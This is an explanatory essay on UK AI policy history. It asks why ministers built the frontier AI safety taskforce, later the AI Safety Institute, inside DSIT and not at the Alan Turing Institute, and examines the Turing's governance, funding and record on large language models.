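# Why Britain built its frontier AI safety capacity outside the Alan Turing Institute

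## The Alan Turing Institute, the in-government unit and the question

The Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing, is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It is a charity with offices in the British Library in London. In 2023 the British government wanted a team to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and it hired that team into a new unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Turing was by then eight years old and got most of its income from the state. No known government document explains why ministers did not place the team there.

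The new unit has had four names. Ministers announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). On 14 February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute, a name he thought better reflected its work on risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks.

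### What the Turing is

The Turing is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, with members rather than shareholders. Six bodies founded it in March 2015 to work on data science: the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder that is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). It added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to its 2022–23 accounts (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The Charity Commission's *Governing document THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* still gives the charity's purpose as education for the public benefit "in the fields of data sciences", even after an amendment in February 2024. That wording has not kept the Turing out of AI research, so it is a poor explanation for the events of 2023.

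The charity is directed by trustees, of whom there were eleven in the 2022–23 accounts, six appointed by the founders and five independent. The founding agreement required the founders' appointees to keep a majority and the founders to choose the chair unanimously. EPSRC, the only state body among the founders, appointed one trustee. A panel that reviewed the institute for its funder thought this arrangement had become a hindrance. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the agreement drew trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which sometimes slowed decisions. In February 2024, three months after AISI was set up, the members approved new rules that required at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees and gave the chair a casting vote.

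The state provided most of the Turing's income but did not control the institute. In the year to March 2023, government grants of £32.13 million and government contracts of £5.63 million made up about 72 per cent of its £52.45 million income, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. The founding universities had stopped giving core funding by the time of the review. EPSRC's core grant of about £15 million a year paid for rent, computing, management and part of the research. Most of the remaining income was tied to particular projects or partners.

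For a couple of years before the review, EPSRC had awarded the core grant one year at a time, which the panel thought had kept the Turing from planning ahead. In 2023 EPSRC did not award the £10 million for core operating costs until August, although the financial year had begun in April (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). The institute was also recruiting a new chief executive that spring. A government that wanted to move quickly would have found it an awkward partner then, whatever it thought of the research.

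Ministers could raise or cut the Turing's budget through UKRI and EPSRC, but they could not order its staff onto a new task. For example, when Kyle later wanted the charity to support "the government's AI ambitions", he wrote a letter urging it to do so and to depend less on government money, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*.

### What an in-government unit is

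A unit inside a department has no separate legal existence. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up but said it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The Taskforce's accounting officer was DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, and DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament. Its spending went through the department's accounts and was subject to the same Treasury controls as other DSIT spending.

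In DSIT's *Accounting Officer System Statement 2024* (2024), the permanent secretary describes herself, as accounting officer, as "personally responsible" for safeguarding the department's public funds. The Treasury limits what she may commit without its consent, and she delegates authority within those limits through directors general and directors to deputy directors.

Unusually, the Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He was still subject to the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules and, according to DSIT's register, agreed measures with the permanent secretary on his appointment to deal with his financial interests.

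UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a newer research funder, are arm's-length bodies, which fall between a department and a charity. Each has its own board and accounting officer, while a sponsor team in DSIT watches its performance. The Turing is further removed from the department. DSIT (2026) includes a diagram of the department's accountability system that names UKRI, ARIA and, as a joint venture, the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory, but not the Turing.

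The charity had looser rules on pay and hiring than a government department. A committee of its trustees approves the pay of the chair, the chief executive and the chief executive's direct reports, using the market rate as its criterion. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments, with some exceptions, to select civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, and departments pay them by grade. After the AI Safety Institute had grown to about 250 staff, its job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* offered a senior manager between £81,000 and £117,800. Anyone leaving the Taskforce was also subject to the government's business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs that former officials may take.

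Procurement is probably a smaller difference between the Turing and an in-government unit. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, then in force, required departments to open their larger contracts to competition, but they also covered non-commercial bodies financed mostly by the state, which seems to describe the Turing.

| | The Turing in 2023 | The Taskforce in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity and company limited by guarantee | Part of DSIT |
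| Who directs it | Eleven trustees, six of them founders' appointees | DSIT's ministers; the chair also reports to the prime minister |
| Who answers for its money | The trustees | The permanent secretary, and ministers in Parliament |
| Where the money comes from | Mostly government grants and contracts, with some from companies and foundations | DSIT's budget |
| Senior pay | Market rate, by decision of a trustees' committee | Civil service grades |
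| What a new task requires | The trustees' agreement, and usually a new grant | A ministerial decision, within Treasury limits |

### What the unit had to do

The Taskforce worked on frontier AI, a term that usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the spring of 2023, these included OpenAI's GPT-4. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the term "contested" and uses it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. AISI's scope also included single-purpose systems that could do great harm.

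The same paper defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that matter for safety. Suppose testers want to know whether a model would help an amateur plan a biological attack. They could set two groups of volunteers the same planning exercise, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and the model, and ask a specialist to mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The difference between the groups' marks is an estimate of how much the model helps. DSIT said that an evaluation is not a pass-or-fail test and that AISI would not decide whether a company could release a model.

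Even this simple test needs two things that are hard to get. The specialist has to know which steps amateurs fail at in practice, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. For the results to arrive before the public has the model, the company must also give the testers early access, known as pre-deployment access.

In the paper, DSIT listed four areas for AISI's early evaluations: abilities that would help criminals or attackers, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. It named the Turing among several British bodies whose existing work AISI would build on when evaluating effects on society. It did not mention the Turing doing the testing itself.

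### The options and the evidence

In 2023, ministers could pay the Turing to do frontier AI safety work, found a new independent laboratory, or build a unit inside a department. They had already announced the unit in April when the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former foreign secretary William Hague proposed a laboratory in June, under the placeholder name Sentinel. A good explanation of the ministers' choice has to account for why they rejected both the Turing and a new laboratory. Weak expertise at the Turing, for instance, would be a reason to look elsewhere, but it would not explain why they rejected a new laboratory.

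The best evidence for why Britain made this choice is the reasons that ministers, officials or the unit gave at the time, but their dates matter. The Taskforce's progress report appeared in September 2023 and DSIT's paper on AISI in November, months after the April announcement, and neither compares the department with the Turing as a home for the work. The job also changed during those months. The Taskforce's original brief included finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, and DSIT kept those functions when the rest became AISI. Arguments that applied in November for keeping safety tests inside government may therefore not have been made in April.

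Outsiders' advice to ministers is weaker evidence of motive. It shows that an idea was in circulation, and the Blair and Hague proposal came too late to have prompted the original announcement. The inferences commentators drew afterwards are weaker still. Ministers cannot have read the EPSRC review before they announced the Taskforce, although its criticisms of the Turing would make a neat explanation. The review panel first met on 10 May 2023, sent the Turing draft feedback in September and finished in December, and EPSRC published the result in 2024. Officials may well have known about the problems the review went on to describe, but that claim needs its own evidence. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* reported the panel's criticism alongside the Blair and Hague report, and a reader could easily mistake the combination for an account of what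 ministers had been thinking.

### Five explanations

Speed is the simplest explanation. On this account, a department could have a team at work within weeks, in time for the international AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and the Turing could not. Statements from the spring of 2023 showing that ministers were working to a deadline would support this explanation, as would cases of the Turing responding too slowly. Some departments told the EPSRC panel of such cases, though others regarded the institute as a trusted adviser. Long delays in civil service hiring would weaken the explanation, as would evidence that the Turing had moved fast when the government needed it. The panel provided some evidence of such speed when it praised a laboratory that the Turing and the Royal Statistical Society set up to answer the government's questions about Covid-19. The argument from speed is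 stronger against creating a new laboratory, which would first have needed a constitution and a board.

The talent argument is that researchers with experience of frontier models would join a government unit but not the Turing. Pay favoured the Turing, which as a charity could offer senior staff a market rate, while the department had to follow civil service grades. Evidence for the argument therefore has to come from recruits who turned down better-paid or academic work and said they did so to work inside government. The argument is weaker if the unit recruited from the same universities as the Turing. Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director, came from Oxford, one of the Turing's founders, and kept his post there.

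A third account is that the Turing had spent its years on other things and knew too little about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Its publications, staff and computing power before 2023 would help test this. The strategy it published in March 2023 lends some support, since it organised research around defence and national security, the environment, and healthcare, and did not make testing frontier models a separate priority. The account would be weaker if the Turing had already done substantial work on language models, or if the department was just as short of expertise when it started. It also doesn't explain why the new people needed to be civil servants, since ministers could have paid the Turing to hire a new team.

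Access may be one reason to build the capacity inside government. Companies might open unreleased models to a government but not to a charity, and some evaluations might rely on secrets that cannot leave the state. DSIT made the second claim in November 2023, when it wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". The first claim would have good support if a company had admitted the Taskforce and refused a comparable outsider. Outsiders who already had access are evidence against both claims. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as the Taskforce noted in its progress report. The Turing had partnerships with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the security service MI5. It is unclear whether those partnerships covered the secrets needed for a weapons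 evaluation, and the answer could settle the second claim either way.

Trust is the hardest of the five to test, partly because it can mean either the neutrality of the evaluator or ministers' confidence in the Turing. The Taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, or companies would be judging their own systems. That is a good reason not to leave evaluation to the companies, but not a reason to prefer a ministry to a charity, which is if anything further from political pressure. Trust therefore explains the choice only if ministers lacked confidence in the Turing or wanted a body that would answer to them. Letters, minutes or testimony from 2023 in which officials doubted the institute's management would support that reading. The EPSRC panel's finding that nobody had defined how the Turing should work for government is suggestive, but it also fits the argument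 from speed, since officials in a hurry would avoid a slow or unclear partner. Continued public funding and commissions would count against strong distrust. The Turing was already leading the AI Standards Hub, a government initiative launched in October 2022, and after the review EPSRC awarded it £100 million over five years.

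## 2015 to 2022: what the Turing had to offer on large language models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Turing was already planning work on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind it. Documents from the time contradict critics' later claim that the institute ignored LLMs until 2023, but they mostly describe meetings and plans. None mentions a full-time team that could have started testing frontier models in spring 2023.

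### The foundation models programme

Two years before ministers announced the Taskforce, the Turing's funder, UKRI, was pleased with the institute. UKRI's *Transforming Our World With AI* (2021) proposed a national network of AI researchers and companies, convened by "a central organisation building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute". UKRI also wanted research on practical uses of AI in health, the environment, agriculture, security and government policy. In line with this advice, the Turing largely spent its effort on bringing people together and on applications.

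In May 2022, the Turing chose Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, to lead AI Foundations, a new programme on the basic science of AI. According to Hertford College's *Mike Wooldridge to lead AI expansion at Alan Turing Institute* (2022), this was a significant expansion for the institute and followed the aims of the government's National AI Strategy.

By December 2022 the Turing also had a programme on foundation models, which developers train on a very large body of unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. LLMs are the foundation models that work with text. The evidence for the programme is *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo by the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government. The Turing had been consulting public bodies, companies and possible users about what Britain needed. Its work pointed to a need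 for a large computing facility, research on how to build LLMs, training for new specialists and ways to involve start-ups.

That list gives a fair idea of what the Turing lacked. It also suggests that the programme aimed to help Britain build its own model, which is different work from testing OpenAI's. The council warned that hostile states might use LLMs to find software weaknesses and write code to exploit them, but it proposed building a national LLM in response.

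The memo is good evidence that the programme existed, but it is not independent evidence of the programme's quality, because Neil Lawrence, who led the council's later work on foundation models, was a senior fellow of the Turing. *AI Council*, a list by the Cambridge research group ML@CL of its work with the council, includes a letter on LLMs to the science minister that same month, so ministers may also have heard of the programme.

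Every British university was short of computing power. The AI Council's later briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), cited estimates that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had cost between $5 million and $12 million to train. At the exchange rates of the time, one such training run would have used roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the Turing's annual core grant of about £15 million. Testing a finished model costs much less, especially if the company runs it on its own machines, so the shortage limited the Turing's ability to build models more than its ability to test them.

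The Turing planned a one-day symposium on foundation models for 14 December 2022, according to *Exploring foundation models*, a notice by the mathematics research project Maths4DL. ChatGPT came out only two weeks before that date, so the organisers had probably started work before its release. They postponed the event to February 2023. The new announcement, the Bayes Centre's *Exploring foundation models*, said the models had "limited capabilities" in common-sense reasoning and problem-solving, and gave computer code as one of their first practical uses.

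About 350 people attended the Turing's conference on large language models in February 2023. BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023), an attendee's report for specialists in search technology, says they seemed to be the whole of British machine learning research. Speakers discussed how hard it is to evaluate a model when its developer keeps the design secret. Percy Liang of Stanford University presented HELM, a benchmark that at the time compared 34 models across 42 scenarios using 57 measures. The attendee was less impressed by a speaker who spent 25 minutes on examples of the models' mistakes without discussing their causes.

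The symposium shows that the Turing took evaluation seriously before the government announced the Taskforce, and that it could fill a hall with the right people. But the most developed evaluation work the attendee described was Stanford's. A benchmark such as HELM also doesn't measure how much a model would help an amateur plan a biological attack, which was the sort of question AISI would later have to answer.

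### Part-time fellows and permanent staff

Many of the Turing's researchers had another employer. Wooldridge was still a professor at Oxford when he took on AI Foundations. When Lawrence wrote to the technology secretary in June 2023, he signed as a professor at Cambridge, a visiting professor at Sheffield, interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a member of the AI Council and a senior AI fellow at the Turing. Hannah Rose Kirk studied how human feedback can align LLMs with people's values, which is close to what a frontier safety team would need. She was a doctoral student at Oxford and a part-time data scientist at the Turing, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Written evidence (LLM0074)* to a parliamentary inquiry in 2023.

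The fullest account of how this worked in practice is a hostile essay called *How not to build an AI Institute*, which appeared online in spring 2025 and which Muffett (2025) reposted on his blog, DropSafe. The essayist interviewed current and former Turing staff, research funders, academics and civil servants, and quoted them anonymously. The likely author is Alex Chalmers, an editor at *Works in Progress* who also writes a policy newsletter. In an August article for UnHerd, Chalmers (2025) made the same central complaint, that governments had handed science policy to universities and research councils instead of building capable institutions.

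The essayist writes that Turing fellows kept their main post at a university and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. Their universities decided their promotion and most of their duties, so the Turing could offer them projects but could not simply reassign them. A former employee described the fellows as "a set of sole traders" with little reason to collaborate, and remembered some colleagues contributing while others treated the place as "a fancy coffee room".

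Accounts from unnamed former employees call for caution, but Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked at the institute and is friendlier to it, agrees with part of this one. In *Ten years of Turing* (2025), he calls the institute's original set-up "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. He puts some of the blame on UKRI's "broken" partnership model and on informal government pressure that undermined the independence of research.

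Crowcroft counts the institute's research engineering group among its successes. Its members were the institute's own technical staff and would have been the obvious core of a testing team, but it is not clear how much they had worked with LLMs by 2022.

The defence and security programme is a stronger counterexample. Even the essayist admires it, and writes that it had its own team and research agenda and ran independently of the rest of the institute. Its best-known part is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which publishes research on technology and national security. A security researcher at Google DeepMind told the essayist that CETaS was "the best bit of Turing". The charity could evidently support a standing team with a clear purpose. However, much of what CETaS published was policy analysis, and being good at that does not show that it could have tested a frontier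 model.

Employing part-time academics can't have been a decisive objection either, since the Taskforce's own research director kept his post at Oxford. The Turing's difficulty was that it had so many part-time academics and few full-time specialists for them to lead. It kept this arrangement when it later built up its work on evaluation. At its workshop *Evaluating Foundation/Frontier Models*, the leaders of the institute's foundation models theme were professors at Leeds and Oxford.

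### The universities' money

Partner universities paid to belong to the Turing and also received grants from it. The essayist argues that this made them more interested in getting their money back than in building the institute. Each partner appointed a liaison director, whose real job, in the essayist's view, was to win as much of the Turing's money as possible for their university. A former insider said the founders were both "customers and suppliers".

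The essayist's main example is from 2019, when the five founding universities paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

| 2019 | Paid in | Received in grants | Received for each £1 paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five founding universities | £5 million | £9.8 million | £1.96 |
| Newer partners | £8 million | Under £4 million | Under 50p |
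| All partners | £13 million | Under £13.8 million | Under £1.07 |

These figures come only from the essay and still need checking against the Turing's accounts for the year. They are consistent with the institute's membership, since eight universities joined in 2018, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. Each newer partner would therefore have paid £1 million, the same as each founder.

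If the figures are right, the universities as a group got back about what they had put in. The founders received £4.8 million more than they contributed, and the newer partners received more than £4 million less than they contributed. That looks unfair to the newer partners, but it is not evidence that the universities as a whole were draining the institute's funds.

The essayist's description of the founders' gain as "profit" is also misleading, because a research grant pays for work. The essayist notes elsewhere that research councils typically cover only 80 per cent of a university project's full cost. If the Turing paid at the same rate, the founders did £12.25 million of research for their £9.8 million and covered the other £2.45 million themselves.

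The stronger criticism is that the money paid for researchers the Turing did not employ. At an assumed cost of £100,000 a year each, £9.8 million would have paid for nearly a hundred full-time staff. The institute chose to buy research from its members instead, and when a project ended, the people and their skills stayed with the universities. The founders' core contributions had stopped by the time of the EPSRC review, but ministers in 2023 still saw the result of the 2019 arrangement, an institute with a large network and a small permanent staff for its size.

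### Did the Turing miss language models?

Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK" in 2023, according to the essay on Muffett's blog. He was speaking of developing AI, not testing it. The society's formal position, set out in *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), was different: it asked the government to invest urgently in a new Centre for AI Evaluation. This suggests the society did not think the Turing or anyone else was already doing enough evaluation.

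The essayist goes further than Goodson and claims that until early 2023 the Turing's output "did not mention language models at all". That is wrong if output includes programmes and events, as the AI Council's memo and the plans for the December symposium show, but it may be nearly right about the institute's flagship publications. The essayist found one reference to LLMs in the 66 pages of *Turing 2.0*, the strategy the institute published in March 2023. A count like this can miss passages on "foundation models", the name the Turing used for its own programme. Even so, one reference four months after ChatGPT's release suggests that LLMs were not a priority in the strategy.

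The Turing had many other priorities. From 2016 it worked with British Airways on forecasting demand for flights, with Accenture on detecting telecoms fraud and with Samsung on recommending games to phone users. Much of its work on AI dealt with ethics and public policy, and one former insider told an essayist that many technical academics "just got fed up and walked away". The institute later accepted part of this criticism, writing in its 2023–24 report that it would have more impact if it became more focused.

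British computer science had a similar gap. According to the essayist, its senior academics were strongest in older approaches such as symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and many doubted that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, would keep improving as models grew. Wooldridge was one of them, and in 2023 he described what LLMs do as "prompt completion" and compared it to the way a phone suggests the next word. A sceptic can still test models well, perhaps more strictly than an enthusiast, but someone who thinks of an LLM as a better version of predictive text is unlikely to have built a team to look for dangerous abilities in it.

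The Turing's senior researchers replied that LLMs had taken the whole world by surprise. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," Wooldridge said in 2023. The essayist answers that Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth had covered LLMs in their *State of AI Report* in 2019, the same year British newspapers reported OpenAI's initial refusal to release its GPT-2 model. In 2023 ministers made Hogarth chair of the Taskforce.

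Wooldridge's defence is more convincing when the Turing is compared with other British institutions than with the field as a whole. The AI Council left LLMs out of its 2021 roadmap, and when Blair and Hague criticised the Turing's strategy in June 2023 for barely mentioning LLMs, they made the same criticism of Cambridge's and the government's strategies. But a national AI institute exists partly to notice such developments first, so the fact that most of official Britain also missed them does little to excuse the Turing.

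Adrian Smith, then the Turing's chief executive, pointed to the briefings, training and roundtables on large language models that it had provided for officials. The essayist took this answer as further proof of the problem, which seems harsh, since a national institute ought to brief the government. But the answer does fit the rest of the record, in which the Turing mostly advised on LLMs and brought people together to discuss them.

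### The Covid analysis

In the essayist's most damaging story, a former government insider asked the Turing for technical analysis during the pandemic and waited 18 months for work that a competent team could have finished in one month. By the time the analysis arrived, the pandemic was over and it was useless. The insider also found the institute's leaders more interested in what they could charge than in being a good partner.

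The insider, the department and the analysis are all unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the story. It is also unclear how much of the 18 months went on the analysis and how much on contracts or waiting for data. The story is plausible because some departments made similar complaints to the EPSRC panel, but the panel also praised the Covid-19 laboratory that the Turing ran with the Royal Statistical Society. The institute may have been fast on one pandemic project and very slow on another. An official who had been through the slow one would have had good reason to look elsewhere in 2023, but there is no evidence that this person had any say in the decision.

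### What the Turing told the Lords

In September 2023 the Alan Turing Institute sent its researchers' views on LLMs to an inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The submission is the best statement of what they knew, but they wrote it five months after ministers announced the Taskforce and after a year of intense public interest in LLMs.

Turing staff wrote that AI researchers had been interested in large language models for years before ChatGPT, and that the public, the press and politicians became more interested in November 2022. This weakens the defence that the models surprised everyone. The staff could still fairly say that ChatGPT's success had surprised them, but not that the technology had.

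The submission also shows that the researchers understood the Taskforce's problem well. Companies had produced new abilities by training larger models on more data of the same type, and nobody could predict what still larger models would do. The researchers expected models to keep growing despite a shortage of chips. They thought the risks, which included weapons and cyber-attacks, would be hard to judge without better tests. As an example, they cited an experiment in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to generate them from synthetic DNA.

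They were less worried than some ministers about distant dangers. The only major breakthrough they expected within three years was models that combined text with other kinds of data or technology. They thought existential risk was worth considering but "should not distract from immediate concerns" such as bias, misinformation and malicious use. In his June letter, Lawrence had also warned the technology secretary against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". Ministers who feared losing control of AI might have wanted a team that shared their concern.

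In summarising their recommendations, the Turing's researchers suggested that AI companies voluntarily tell a central government body about the computing power, training data and test results behind their models, and did not ask for the testing to move to their institute. They also wanted academics to have early access to frontier models, because most specialised AI expertise outside industry was in universities rather than government. That is a serious argument against building a testing team from nothing inside a department, or at least for giving it academic partners. But the researchers acknowledged that most academic work on the safety of LLMs had relied on openly available models, so little of the universities' expertise came from working inside the most advanced systems.

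### What ministers could have known in early 2023

Much of this evidence came too late to influence the decision to create the Taskforce. The essayist writes that the government set up AISI because it was dissatisfied with the universities' advice, but cites no minister, official or document to support this.

Before April 2023, an official could have found out that AI Foundations was less than a year old, that the foundation models programme was still working out what it needed, and that the new strategy contained little about LLMs. The official could reasonably have concluded that the Turing could advise and gather experts immediately but would have to recruit before it could test frontier models.

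The same official could not have concluded from this record that the Turing would recruit badly, because its defence programme had built a respected team within the charity. The record was no reason to prefer a government department either. The AI Council had told the government in December that the whole country was behind on LLMs, so whoever took on the work would need people from AI companies or from the few university groups that studied frontier models. Ministers could not have learned from the Turing's publications which employer those people would choose.

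## November 2022 to April 2023: ministers choose a taskforce

Ministers chose the form of the new unit before they had settled what it should do. They announced it in March 2023, in a paper on defence and foreign policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. They did not, in either announcement, give it the job of testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. There was also no public plan yet for the international AI summit of November 2023, which would have been the obvious reason to hurry. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced the summit in June.

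### From ChatGPT to the first announcement

Sunak had been in office for a few weeks when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early 2023 it had about 100 million monthly users. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a government that worried about weak growth and looked to technology to boost it.

In December 2022 the AI Council warned ministers that without a national capability in LLMs, Britain would face a technology gap that would widen over time. It also argued that LLMs needed "a critical mass of resources and expertise" in one place, whereas other kinds of AI were better spread around. This was an argument against giving the work to the Turing, which was roughly a loose network of universities, but the council did not draw that conclusion. It listed the Turing as one partner alongside universities, companies, government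 and the research funder ARIA, and asked ministers to examine the options.

Two months later Sunak created DSIT from parts of two older departments. Its secretary of state got a permanent seat on the National Security Council and deputised for the prime minister on the committee that set science policy. The new department worked mainly on technology and its head had regular access to the prime minister, so it was an obvious place to put a new AI unit.

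The government announced three policies in March. The Budget committed about £900 million to computing power, after a review led by the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. A white paper left AI regulation to existing regulators and said that specific rules for foundation models would be "premature". The Integrated Review Refresh, a paper on defence and foreign policy, promised a "government-industry task force" on foundation models that would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

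The taskforce was to "advance UK sovereign capability" in these models and advise ministers directly. Sovereign capability usually means that a country can build or control a technology without depending on foreign companies, but the government used the term loosely. Its policy was to own some important technologies, develop others with allies and secure access to the rest, and it did not say which approach it meant for LLMs. It left that to the taskforce, which had to draw up "a clear mission" as one of its first jobs.

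### What the £100 million was for

The UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, said the money would go on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They hoped AI would speed up diagnoses in hospitals and free teachers from paperwork. The Taskforce would also help decide how to spend the £900 million for computing.

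Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI systems "the greatest capability we can develop" and said the Taskforce would give it priority because businesses and the public would not adopt AI they did not trust. That is a different concern from whether someone could use AI as a weapon. The government said nothing in April about examining American companies' models before release, or about biological or cyber-attacks.

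The law firm Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a client note from the same day, describes the Taskforce as developing models "meant to rival AI technologies like ChatGPT". Ministers had not quite promised that, and the budget was small for the purpose. Matt Clifford, who advised them on the Taskforce, later told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that he expected the next generation to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. On those figures, £100 million might have paid for one model of GPT-4's size, but a competitor to its successors would have cost at least $600 million.

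The taskforce's original purpose suggests a reason for putting it inside government that has little to do with the Turing's quality. Buying software for hospitals and schools and deciding where to put a public supercomputer are government work. A charity can advise on both, but it cannot commit a department's money. No minister is known to have given this reason, but it fits what ministers said the money was for, and it would explain why they saw no need to compare the department with other possible hosts.

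The size of the budget may also have mattered. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official responsible for digital technology, told MPs in November that the £100 million covered two financial years. At £50 million a year, sending it through the Turing would have almost doubled the institute's income while it was looking for a new chief executive.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers said in April that they had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines from 2020. The comparison is the best evidence that they wanted speed. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, a 2026 essay by Coleman and the former Treasury special adviser Ed Lawrence, explains why the vaccine unit had worked.

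In their account, the vaccine team could measure its progress by how many vaccines it had bought and how many doses it had delivered by a given date. It had a ring-fenced budget and a fast track for ministerial approval, and it could use the powers of several departments. It also worked rather like a venture capital fund, spending early on bets that might fail. Coleman and Lawrence were arguing for a powerful new AI unit, so they had reason to stress the vaccine team's powers. They also acknowledge that it got those powers in a crisis.

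When Sunak's government appointed a chair in June, it added delegated authority to the features it wanted to copy from the unit's predecessor. In an ordinary department, an official who wants to make a large purchase writes a business case, which goes through finance officials to a minister and, above a certain sum, to the Treasury. Delegated authority lets the head of a unit make more of these decisions alone. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised the unit "the same agility and delegated authority" but gave no figure for how much it could spend without further approval.

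| The Vaccine Taskforce | The AI Taskforce, April to June 2023 |
|---|---|
| A measurable aim: vaccines bought and doses delivered by a date | Several aims, with a date only for the first public-service pilots |
| Ring-fenced budget | £100 million of initial funding |
| Fast ministerial approval | A direct line to the prime minister and technology secretary |
| Delegated authority | Promised in June, without a figure |
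| Powers across several departments | None announced |
| Willingness to spend on bets that might fail | No stated policy, though the chair began work quickly and informally |

A prime minister can grant a budget, a direct reporting line and permission to take risks more or less at will, and Sunak granted most of these. He could not copy the Vaccine Taskforce's measurable aim, because nobody had decided what the AI unit was supposed to achieve, and fast approval was of little use until the unit knew what to ask for. Officials could compare vaccine contracts by doses, price and delivery date, but they had no common measure for choosing between more computer chips, a hospital trial and a study of why chatbots make things up.

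The uncertainty lasted into the summer. On 21 June, three days after the government named the taskforce's chair, officials were still asking the AI Council where Britain should concentrate its research on AI safety. On 5 July, more than two months after ministers had announced the money, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a blog post titled *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023).

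The Vaccine Taskforce showed that a unit inside government could be fast, but not that a charity would have been slow. Delegated authority gives civil servants some of the freedom that a charity's trustees already have, and ministers could have ring-fenced a grant to the Turing. The Turing might have lost that advantage, though, because each of its trustees held a veto. Power over other departments was the only feature of the Vaccine Taskforce that ministers plainly could not have given a charity, and they did not announce any such power for the AI unit.

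In July 2026 ministers set up another AI taskforce, this time to transform public services and raise growth, and the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. Coleman and Lawrence worried that the new taskforce would also lack a clear mission.

### Who advised ministers

Clifford was the only adviser the government named in April. He chaired ARIA and ran Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses. He was to advise Sunak and Donelan on the Taskforce until they found a permanent chair. He may already have known something about the Turing's plans, because the AI Council had expected a round table with ARIA in January to develop ideas for research on LLMs. There is no known statement by him from that spring about the Turing's suitability.

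The AI Council sent ministers a second paper in April, written by a group that included Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty. The paper mentions the taskforce announced in March but not the £100 million, so the group probably finished it before 24 April. The council proposed an "AI proving ground" to test foundation models before anyone deployed them. It took the idea from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a forerunner of NASA that the American government set up in 1915 when it feared falling behind Europe in aviation. The committee tested aircraft that others had built, in wind tunnels and in flight, and its engineers worked with manufacturers to fix the faults they found.

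This proposal is much closer to what the AI Safety Institute became than anything ministers said in April. The government had therefore received the idea of a national testing centre before evaluation became the Taskforce's main work. The council wanted the proving ground to have a national profile, excellent equipment and well-known scientists in charge, but it did not say whether it should belong to the Turing, a department or a new body. Several council members knew the Turing well, including Adrian Smith, who ran it. They could have recommended the institute for the job in this paper but did not.

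The department moved quickly once it had the money. According to minutes of the AI Council (2023), DSIT's head of digital regulation was running the Taskforce by 26 April, two days after the announcement. A department can do this by reassigning an official, whereas the Turing would first have needed a grant. The council's members offered the Taskforce their support at the meeting, which Smith did not attend.

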